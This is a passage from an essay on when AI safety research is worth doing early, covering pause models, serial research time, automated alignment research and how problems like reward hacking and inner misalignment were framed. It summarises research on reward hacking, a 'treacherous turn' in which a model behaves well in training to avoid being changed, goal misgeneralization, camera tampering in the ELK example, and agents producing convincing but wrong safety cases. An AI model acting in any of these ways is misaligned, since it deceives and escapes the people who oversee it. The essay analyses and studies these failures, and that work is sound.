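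Bostrom's rates also change the case against safety work that speeds up AI. If AGI would otherwise be five years away, the initial risk is 20 percent, and safety progresses at the slower rate until AGI exists, the best plan in the model is to develop AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. This plan replaces months before AGI exists, which each cut risk by 0.09 percentage points, with months of pause, the earliest of which cut it by 1.9 points each. But it works only if somebody can enforce the pause, and Bostrom warns that a badly run one could do more harm than good. Someone who also cared about future generations would presumably accept much longer delays, since the lives lost by waiting would matter less compared with the loss of everyone who might ever live.

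Nobody has measured these rates. But if they do jump after AGI, a month added to the pause would reduce risk as much as one or two years of the whole field's work beforehand. Getting the tests and tools that researchers would need during the pause ready sooner could then be worth far more than gaining the same time on a safeguard for today's models.

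## Whether some safety research needs an early start

Safety research may go much faster once developers have AGI to study, and many more people may be working on it by then. If so, a late start would do little harm unless some of the research can't be hurried. Research is serial if its steps must follow one another, so that extra people can't shorten it much, and parallel if many people can each do a piece at the same time.

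### A model with a 25-year bottleneck

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that alignment's scarcest resource is serial time. In Soares's deliberately simple model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. The other 100 form four chunks that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them.

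Different people can work on the four chunks at once. If everybody starts together and p people do the parallel work, with p no higher than 180, the project takes

T = max(25, 900/p) years

If 36 people do the parallel work and one person works on each chunk, the project takes 25 years. Putting 180 people on the parallel work would finish that part in five years, but the project would still take 25 because the chunks take that long.

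If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares was answering people who defend work that speeds up both safety and capabilities on the grounds that it helps safety more.

In this model, speeding up the parallel part does not bring the finishing date closer, even if nobody else would have done that work. But if a researcher starts a 25-year chunk eight months before anyone else would have, that chunk ends eight months sooner, which later hiring could not have achieved. The whole project finishes eight months sooner only if the other three chunks are also done by then, because it needs all four.

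But parallel work has time to spare only if enough people do it. Soares suggested that the 900 person-years would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. At that rate, twenty people would do the work of one. Around that time, one commenter put the number of people working on AI safety at about 300. They would do the work of 15 and need 60 years for the parallel part, which would then finish last. The serial part would take longer than the parallel part only if the field had more than about 720 people.

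### Where the 25 years come from

Soares gives no measurement to support the 25-year figure, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Losing two years makes the work late only if the longest chunk takes between 24 and 26 years, because a shorter chunk would still finish in time and a longer one would have been too late anyway. Uncertainty about the dates also weakens the result. If the gap between the two dates has a standard deviation of five years, losing two years cuts the chance of finishing in time from about 58 percent to 42 percent.

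The argument that some safety research needs long stretches of work is based on the history of other fields. Soares thinks that some advances need one person to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts, as Einstein did for general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck did for algebraic geometry. He also thinks that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, from which a new generation learns enough to understand the problem while still young enough to see it differently. If alignment needs three such rounds, a five-year rush won't be enough, and Soares regards even 25 years as fast.

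Both of those advances took less than 25 years. Grothendieck did most of the work in about 15, with important help from Jean Dieudonné in writing his main treatise. Einstein developed general relativity in eight, from 1907 to 1915, with important help from Marcel Grossmann, who introduced him to the geometry it needed. But that geometry went back to a lecture Bernhard Riemann gave in 1854, 61 years before Einstein finished. How long an advance took depends on which earlier steps we count, and nobody knows how many of the steps needed for alignment have already been taken.

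The evidence on generations is mixed too. After eminent life scientists died, outsiders brought new ideas into their subfields, as Soares would expect, but the outsiders needed only about five years to make up for the drop in output from the scientists' coauthors.

Within AI safety, sparse autoencoders went from a published suggestion to two working demonstrations in about a year. RLHF took seven years to go from Christiano's 2015 proposal to InstructGPT, though researchers spent some of that time waiting for better models. Soares could reply that these are the wrong cases, since he expects experiments on existing systems to be fairly parallel and theories of how minds work to be the most serial. Ten years after logical induction, nobody has turned this kind of theory into a reliable way to aim a powerful AI at a chosen goal. That could mean the work must be done in sequence and takes a long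 time, the approach is wrong, or too few people have tried.

AI safety research is plausibly short of people. *PSA*, a forum post, argues that hardly anyone works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and the few it lists include the Alignment Research Center and parts of Google DeepMind. Even a piece of research that takes 25 years progresses only while someone is working on it.

One critic pointed out that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics or theory, while engineers can usually divide up their work, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody has worked out how to do it in principle. Another commenter doubted that safety needs a complete theory first. If practical methods can align each generation of models, and those models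 help researchers align the next, there may be no 25-year chunk.

### Researchers who do not stack

Soares also argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish about four times as fast. People capable of leading research tend to start a new direction instead of joining an existing one. Soares thinks Christiano's research and that of MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky don't speed each other up at all. Good assistants might double one leader's speed. Soares tried several ways to get leaders to pursue the same direction, and failed.

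If every approach would succeed after exactly 30 years, adding approaches wouldn't bring success sooner. If instead each approach has the same chance of succeeding in any year, with an average wait of 30 years, the first of n independent approaches succeeds after 30/n years on average. That is the same speedup as dividing one job perfectly among n people. In an intermediate case, each approach needs at least 20 years, followed by a random wait that averages 10, and the first success comes after 20 + 10/n years on average.

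| Separate approaches | Each takes exactly 30 years | Random, averaging 30 years | At least 20 years, then random, averaging 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 3 | 30 years | 10 years | 23 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 3 years | 21 years |

So even researchers who never help each other can bring the first success much closer, unless every approach has a long minimum time.

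Safety research may also fail to build on itself partly because of the field's habits. Academic journals push researchers to build on earlier work, while online forums often reward them for inventing their own frameworks. A commenter on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, a 2013 essay by Yudkowsky, noted that institutions such as peer review already help mathematicians divide up work that seems to need doing in sequence. It may also make sense for researchers to pursue different directions while nobody knows which one is right.

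Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, starts from the same shortage of serial time. Since existing teams may not have enough time, he recommends supporting more research programmes in parallel, chosen so that they are likely to fail for different reasons. For example, if ten programmes each had an independent 5 percent chance of succeeding early, the chance of at least one early success would be about 40 percent. Kidd thinks the field mainly lacks research leaders, since engineers and other contributors are easier to train or hire. He thinks the best way to produce leaders faster is good mentoring among a group of peers.

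### Why most of the useful work may come late

In the 2013 essay, Yudkowsky argued that faster economic growth might be bad for humanity's chances, because safety work seemed to depend more on insights that build on one another, while developers of dangerous AI could put together many separate pieces and use more computing power. He gave odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that safety contains problems that are harder to divide up. Christiano objected that the argument needed a long list of claims, and put the chance that all of them were true below 1 percent. Yudkowsky replied that you can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting one route to it into many steps and ignoring the other routes.

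Christiano doesn't think safety research is notably harder to parallelise than other AI research. When he defended his work on RLHF, he noted that capabilities research also has diminishing returns when more people work on it at once.

A general speed-up in AI research can hurt safety if serial safety work doesn't speed up as much. Suppose AGI is 26 years away and the serial safety work takes 25 years. If all other AI research becomes 20 percent faster, AGI arrives in 26/1.2, or about 21.7 years. The safety work then finishes too late, unless it also becomes 20 percent faster and takes 25/1.2, or about 20.8 years.

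*Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) reproduces a conversation in which Christiano said a general speed-up in progress would be roughly neutral for alignment. He would welcome a world with twice as many people in machine learning if half of them really cared about the long term, though he accepted that it would leave less time to think about alignment. Bensinger disagreed and thought a general speed-up would be bad.

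Capabilities research may have a serial bottleneck of its own. If so, safety researchers who speed up only the parallel part don't bring AGI any closer, and Soares's complaint against them fails. His argument is strongest if developers can reach AGI mainly by scaling up and adjusting what they already have.

Christiano also expects most effective safety work to happen when AI systems are close to posing a risk. The problems should be more obvious by then, so more people will want to work on them. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among arguments against slowing down, the stronger claim that developers should get as close as they can to dangerous AI, then stop and do the safety work.

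Soares doubts they would stop for long, and thinks even a huge late effort could fail. If 10,000 researchers turned to safety three years before the deadline, they could do 30,000 person-years of work, thirty times what the model requires, but a 25-year chunk that nobody had started would still need another 22 years at the deadline.

If Christiano is right, later researchers would redo much of the early work, and would do it in time. If Soares is right, they could replace the early experiments but not the early years of theory. However, some serial research can't start early. A commenter on Soares's post gave the example of interpretability. People can understand little of what small networks learn from handwritten digits, but much of what larger networks learn from varied photographs. Much of the research meant to follow early RLHF also had to wait for larger models.

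### Ord's reasons for waiting and for starting early

In his 2014 essay on the timing of work on existential risk, Ord weighed one main reason for waiting against four for starting early. The reason for waiting is what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that another danger was greater, that another part of the AI problem mattered more, or that policy work would have done more good. Mainstream researchers might also have done the same work anyway.

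Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, both for these reasons and because later researchers would have better tools. His guess combines all of these effects, so we can't infer from it how often others would have done the work. The average can also hide large successes, such as Christiano's early and specific idea of a learned reward model.

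The reasons for starting early are:

- **Course setting.** Correcting a mistaken direction saves more effort the sooner it happens.
- **Self-improvement.** People and organisations can use new skills for longer if they acquire them early.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of later work.
- **Serial depth.** Some projects have many stages, each of which must be complete before the next begins, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

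Ord thought that early labour spent on growth, or on finding a better direction, could plausibly produce ten times as much value. If this guess and Ord's guess about early specific research are both measured against the same hour of later research, an early hour spent this way would be worth at least a hundred early hours of specific research. Ord made exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real, attracts academics to the subject or keeps a young movement going.

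He was least certain about serial depth. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, compared with Soares's 25 years. Neither figure comes from safety research, and they support opposite advice. Most early theory can wait if the longest chain of sequential steps takes two years, but people should have started long ago if it takes 25.

### When the horizon is a few years

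When Ord wrote, the danger seemed 25 to 35 years away, because experts in surveys gave median dates of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI. Twelve years have passed since then, and many forecasters now expect powerful AI sooner than the surveys suggested.

A short horizon most weakens the case for growing the movement. If a movement grows by 15 percent a year, it has about 66 members after 30 years for each person recruited at the start, but only 1.5 after three years. Nearsightedness also matters less, because researchers can experiment on models that may resemble the dangerous ones, and they have less to gain by waiting for better tools. Both changes favour direct research over recruitment. Training people still makes sense if they can contribute within a year or two.

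When research steps must be done in order, a short deadline makes it urgent to start short chains of work, while long chains may not finish in time. The table shows the chance that a chain of research started now would finish before the deadline, using the forecasts by Kokotajlo and Ord as rough guides to when that is. The last two figures for Ord assume that his probability is spread evenly between 2029 and 2038.

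| Length of chain | Finishing date | On Kokotajlo's forecast | On Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | early 2029 | 72% | 90% |
| 6 years | early 2033 | 37% | 72% |
| 10 years | early 2037 | 24% | 54% |

A safeguard that needs two years of serial work is worth starting at once, since even a short delay could leave it unfinished. If a project needs ten years of serial work, starting it one year sooner raises its chance of finishing in time by three or four percentage points under either forecast. A 25-year project would end in about 2052. It might still finish in time, since both forecasters give at least a 10 percent chance that the deadline falls after 2050, but it would have to be very valuable to be worth choosing over shorter projects.

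These figures assume that serial work keeps its present speed. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that when people become more productive, one person can do in sequence what used to take several. If AI systems make researchers more productive in this way, ten years of serial work might take only three or four, and there would be less reason to start it now.

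## Whether AI systems will do the later research anyway

If AI systems can shorten ten years of serial research to three or four, they can presumably shorten most other research too. This gives the comes-anyway view a new form, in which the "others" who would soon reach a safety result are AI systems. A result that takes people a year of work now might later take AI systems a few days or weeks, so working on it today would save very little time.

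Suppose a result needs another 12 months of human work, and in six months AI systems arrive that do research ten times as fast as people. By then people have done half the work. The machines do the other half in 0.6 months, so the result arrives after 6.6 months. Even someone who could finish it today would gain only 6.6 months. In general, if w months of human work remain, and machines that work s times as fast as people arrive after t months, before people have finished, the result arrives after

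t + (w − t)/s months

If people can't finish the research before AI systems can do it, their work saves much less time. A month of it saves the AI systems only a tenth of a month, or about three days.

Nobody knows when such machines will arrive, and this uncertainty preserves much of the value of working now. Suppose they are equally likely to arrive in 6 months or in 36. A result not finished today would arrive in month 6.6 in the first case and month 12 in the second, so finishing it today gains 9.3 months on average.

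### What research agents can do so far

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, models would reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in about 22 months, after a little over six more doublings.

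METR's new tests also included work that calls for judgment, and models did worse at it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI measures how well its agents do tasks that its own researchers give them. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks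 to hand over. Success also varied with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

These figures are far below what METR's trend suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time, and found that extrapolations from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. At METR's pace, closing that gap would take about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure was growing much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

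### AI systems doing alignment research

In 2026 Anthropic twice tested AI agents on alignment research itself. The earlier experiment used a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The score is

(student's result − teacher's result) / (student's full ability − teacher's result)

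If the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the student is capable of 80 percent, the student scores 0.5 by learning to get 70 percent right.

Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier research, and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing findings and code, and scored 0.97. Anthropic put the total at 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. In its technical account, Anthropic suggested that thousands of such agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared in production. A method that works only on the test problem doesn't help build a safeguard, however quickly the agents found it.

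*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes the later experiment, on faults such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent, built with Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time, searching the literature, proposing a method and training a model with it. The best of the agents' methods beat the ideas of 28 safety researchers, who had 2.5 years of experience on average and up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The researchers had only one attempt, so we don't know how they would have done if they could have revised their ideas. Still, giving the agents a human-written idea to start from didn't improve their results.

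This is good evidence that the results would come anyway for faults that researchers can already measure. AI agents can already do the work of a person who thinks up one more way to reduce flattery and tests it on an existing benchmark.

But the agents needed people to supply the problems and the tests. OpenAI's Superalignment team published the weak-to-strong problem and the way of scoring it in December 2023. The later experiment relied on public benchmarks. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging." A good test becomes more useful once agents can use it, because it can guide thousands of experiments instead of a few dozen. Judging by METR's results, models are also still bad at designing good tests.

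### When capabilities research speeds up too

AI systems that speed up safety research will probably speed up capabilities research too, which brings the deadline closer. This may already be happening. After its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

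Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

In the example, suppose that dangerous systems would be 30 months away without AI systems doing research. The result that needs 12 months would be ready 18 months before them. Now suppose that from month 6, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast. The remaining 24 months of progress take 2.4 months, so dangerous systems arrive in month 8.4. If safety research also becomes ten times as fast, the result is ready in month 6.6, just under two months before them. If safety research becomes only twice as fast, the result is ready in month 9, which is three months sooner than without AI but too late.

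If safety and capabilities research both become ten times as fast, a month of safety work done now saves only about three days of the faster period. But the deadline is also ten times as likely to fall on any given day of that period, so gaining those three days can matter as much as gaining a month did before the speedup.

Safety research could speed up by more or less than capabilities research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that doubling the pace of capabilities progress takes roughly a tenfold increase in researchers' labour, because progress also depends on computing power. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. If the model also holds for safety experiments, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the pace, and the result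 in the example arrives in month 7.9 instead of 6.6. A theorist who needs no experiments might get the full tenfold speed-up, but only if AI systems are as good at theory as they are at code.

One safety researcher expected better tools alone to make their work three to five times as fast, then cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times as fast. The researcher had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments took longer and the results were harder to judge.

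Companies also decide how much computing power safety research gets. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. In August OpenAI restricted experiments on its Astra model, then gave its other models extra computing power that offset about 85 percent of the cut. OpenAI gave that figure in a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It wrote that an automated researcher could work on alignment too, but that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace."

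### Trusting what the machines produce

The speed-up may also be smaller for work that is hard to check. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress in AI had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify an answer. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of such problems.

Bowkis, Buhl and Pfau (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research includes tasks with no clear standard of success, where people's judgment is reliably wrong in some ways. They warn that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a system is safe, even if they aren't attempting sabotage. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, which leaves the ones they tend to miss. Agents may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

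Extra reviewers may not help much if they are copies of one model. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 percent of serious mistakes. All three will miss only 1 mistake in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if they always miss the same ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-produced work to be more correlated than those in human work, because the agents share training data and often the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

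So people need a method for checking AI-produced research before they rely on it, which gives that method an earlier deadline than most safeguards. In the first example, suppose the AI systems finish in month 6.6, but nobody can safely use the result until a reliable way to check it is ready in month 12. If an early start makes the checking method ready in month 8, every result already waiting to be checked becomes usable four months sooner. AI systems could help develop the method, but people would then need another way to check that help.

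Some of the candidate methods are old, such as debate and task decomposition, which Christiano hoped early RLHF would make possible. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods face new difficulties when applied to alignment research itself.

### Limits on working in parallel

A company can run a million copies of a good AI researcher, but the copies may not be able to do all the work in parallel. Trammell makes this argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI, 2026). Most economic models of automated research assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell thinks this is implausible, because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would need several rounds of finding, making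 and testing improvements.

AI research has a similar limit because training runs contain steps that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each run shorter. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they find. AI agents may be much better at this than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects this to give a large one-time improvement, after which progress depends on how quickly people or machines find better ways to work in parallel. Progress can still explode if those methods improve as fast as the number of researchers grows. Slower improvement would mean a slower explosion or, in the worst case, a single speedup with no further acceleration.

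Now suppose that three of the six months of work left when the machines arrive are a sequence of experiments that nobody can shorten. The machines do the other three months of work in 0.3 months, so the result arrives in month 9.3. Even with more machines, it couldn't arrive before month 9. The same kind of limit might also slow capabilities research and push back the deadline, so it doesn't always hurt safety.

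METR has found no clear bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the company's recent speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power makes extra labour useless, though such a limit could still appear later. Trammell proposes testing for this limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents stop helping. Safety researchers could run this test on an alignment problem and compare the results with those for a capabilities problem.

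### Proofs and new concepts

Soares expected theory, more than other research, to need decades of serial work, and AI systems have become very good at one part of it. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The next day there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. OpenAI published both versions that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

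The conjecture had been open for 35 years, so the time a problem has stayed open is weak evidence of how long machines will need to solve it. That weakens Soares's case for a 25-year chunk, which relied on how long people took to make past advances. But the models started with an exact statement to prove and 35 years of mathematics developed around it.

In the July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said he was impressed by another AI result, the disproof of Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. But Ord said AI systems hadn't yet shown they could choose interesting questions or invent a new branch of mathematics. Before Shannon, nobody could have asked a machine to prove a theorem about how much information a noisy channel can carry, because nobody had the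 concepts to state one. Ord accepted that AI systems might soon gain these abilities.

Alignment theory needs new concepts as well as proofs, and a computer can't check a concept the way it checks a proof. Suppose an AI system proposes a definition of deception and proves that a certain kind of model never deceives anyone. A computer can confirm that the conclusion follows from the definition, but not that the definition covers a model that misleads people by telling them only selected truths.

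Even ordinary mathematical mistakes take effort to find. On October 6 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Everyone can agree on a sign error once someone points it out, but safety researchers can disagree for years about whether a definition is right.

If machines can now do most of the proving, the time between a well-posed question and its answer may shrink from years to days. Someone who poses the right question six months early could then bring the answer forward by nearly six months. This would make it more valuable to turn a vague worry into an exact problem. Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, had to decide what would count as a good way to assign probabilities to unproved statements before they could prove that one exists.

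### Which present work keeps its value

Which work is worth doing now depends on what AI systems will be able to do and on what they speed up most.

| Assumption | Present work that keeps its value | Present work that loses most of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems won't do research well for several years | Anything people can finish before then | Very little |
| They soon do checkable research well, but not work that needs judgment | Tests, exact problem statements and ways to check AI-produced research | New fixes for faults that existing tests already measure |
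| They soon do all research well, and safety and capabilities speed up equally | Most work that machines can build on | Unfinished work that nobody has written down |
| Capabilities speed up more than safety | Safeguards that people can finish before the speed-up | Long projects that need AI help to finish |
| Safety speeds up more, or developers pause | Ways to check AI-produced research, and tests to use during the pause | Most other technical work |
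| Some steps can't be shortened | Long experiments and chains of theory that could still finish in time | Parallel work that many agents could do at once |

The 2026 measurements fit the second assumption best, but that assumption may not hold for long. When asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's researchers credited them to people, but they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One of the researchers had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

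In the meantime, it is reasonable for safety researchers to spend less time on well-specified problems and more on vaguer, riskier ones that need human judgment. Anthropic's reason for building automated researchers is to free up time for that work. But handing over all the well-specified work has a drawback. Ord pointed out that a researcher who delegates a four-hour task misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it, and people will need that understanding to judge what the machines produce.

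## Whether framing problems is the least replaceable work

AI agents now do well on problems that someone else has stated exactly, so stating problems looks like the scarce skill. The argument for this predates AI agents. Few people know there is anything to solve until someone defines the problem and sets a test for success. After that, many trained people can work on it. Whoever states a problem early therefore changes what others work on, and should be harder to replace than whoever solves it.

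Suppose 50 people could solve a stated problem, each needing five years on average, with the same chance of success in any month. When one of them solves it, the next would have done so about five weeks later, since 60 months divided by the other 49 people is 1.2 months. If only three people could state the problem, and each also needed five years on average, the next would have stated it 30 months after the first. This difference comes entirely from the number of people, so if 50 people could state the problem and only three could solve it, the solvers would be harder to replace.

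There is an economic reason to expect few people to state problems early. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, describes a model by Daron Acemoglu in which scientists divide their time between a technology that sells now and one that may sell later. Someone who improves the later technology may earn nothing, because a rival may overtake them before there is a market. Society benefits from the improvement whoever gets paid, so scientists do less of this early work than would be best for society, and the gap grows with competition. But academics also work for recognition, and a well-known problem statement can bring them a lot of it.

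### Five old worries in a new form

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote when much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligence. They described five problems that researchers could study on existing systems, using the example of an office cleaning robot:

- **Side effects.** It knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round.
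- **Reward hacking.** It shuts its eyes so that it sees no mess.
- **Scalable oversight.** People have too little time to check its work properly.
- **Safe exploration.** It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It cleans an office in ways it learned in a factory.

None of these worries was new. Amodei and colleagues wrote that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizable literature. Less had been written about reward hacking, but economists knew a version of it as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. In one earlier experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had written about side effects in 1994, when they urged AI researchers to formalise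 Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people and proposed a way to tell planning programs what not to disturb.

Few researchers took up that proposal, so an early statement of a problem doesn't always start a field. By 2016 researchers had much better learning systems to experiment on, and people at places such as Google and OpenAI wrote the new paper. Those advantages make it hard to tell how much effect the paper's framing had.

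Some of the people who worked on these problems after Amodei and colleagues described them had started earlier. In 2011 Laurent Orseau and a colleague described the "delusion box", which lets a simulated agent distort its own observations, and Amodei and colleagues later recommended building more realistic versions. Orseau went on to co-write *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments. One of them, as *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains, tests whether an agent can get from one place to another without changing its surroundings irreversibly. Orseau would probably have worked on something similar anyway.

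The 2016 paper also suggested training a model to predict rewards and testing the approach on Atari games. A year later, the main early paper on RLHF did much the same with human feedback. But Amodei and Christiano co-wrote both papers, and Christiano had proposed the basic idea in 2015. Because the same people stated the problem and solved it, we can't tell from this example which part was harder to replace.

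Research on side effects is the best evidence that the agenda changed what people did. The problem had little earlier literature and no obvious customer, yet within three years several groups had proposed ways to penalise an agent for disrupting its environment. The paper's later fame is weaker evidence, because a convenient list would attract citations even if all the research on it would have happened anyway. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls the paper a landmark and goes through its five problems in turn, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still groups them the same way.

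### Inner misalignment under several names

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked what happens if training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its goal might differ from the one its developers trained it on, as evolution selected people for passing on their genes but some people choose not to have children. Inner alignment is their name for the task of making the two goals match. Outer alignment is the separate task of choosing a training goal that matches what the developers want.

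Others had described much of this already. People around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the research, had been discussing "optimization daemons". In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues had defined the "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward used in training and the reward a system's behaviour appears to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues cited both ideas and described inner misalignment as a kind of reward-result gap. They also analysed how a system might behave well in training only to avoid being changed, a danger Bostrom had called the "treacherous turn" in 2014. Since several people had already stated the general problem, somebody would very probably have done so without Hubinger and colleagues.

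Their paper may still have prompted the first experiments. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward, so nobody can tell which goal the agent has learned until it meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. Two years later Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported the first demonstrations of this kind of failure. Besides the game in which the agent ran past the coin, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, and it went for a yellow gem when given a choice between the gem and a red line.

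That experiment is so similar to the red-door example that the example probably inspired it, and Langosco and colleagues listed inner alignment among their keywords. The coin experiment used a game that OpenAI released in December 2018. Anyone who thought of moving the coin could have run the test from then on, but apparently nobody published one until people familiar with the 2019 paper did. This is the most convincing evidence in these cases that a framing made people look for something.

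But mainstream researchers were approaching the same problem from another direction. In November 2020 a large team, mostly at Google, showed that models with equally good test results can behave very differently in use, a problem they called underspecification. Langosco and colleagues compared their own finding to supervised models' reliance on unreliable features, and to the known difficulty of working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Without the 2019 paper, some of these mainstream researchers might still have asked whether a system could skilfully pursue the wrong goal, but we can't tell when.

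Later researchers mostly used a simpler version of the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by a DeepMind team, cites Hubinger and colleagues but drops their assumptions about a system's internal structure. Its definition requires only that a system be capable of doing what its developers intended but consistently do something else. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) credits the concept to the DeepMind team and to Langosco and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), an attempt at a solution, also takes its definition from Langosco and colleagues, but it uses Hubinger and colleagues' term "behavioral objective" for the goal an agent appears to pursue. A later paper can therefore get credit for a definition even when an earlier one shaped the vocabulary.

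### A prize contest and an accidental discovery

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded, published a report on eliciting latent knowledge. GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* quotes its central example. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner chooses actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The model has information about the tampering, but nothing in its training makes it report the tampering. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains a similar difficulty with chatbots, where training can reward answers that match what people already believe as much as it rewards true answers.

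ARC wrote that the core difficulty, translating between an AI's model of the world and a person's, was closely related to an older problem called ontology identification. It described its main contribution as a more precise discussion of the problem and many possible approaches. ARC then held a contest, received 197 proposals within about two months and gave out $274,000 in prizes. The response is direct evidence that a clear statement of a problem can quickly attract people to work on it, although the money must have helped.

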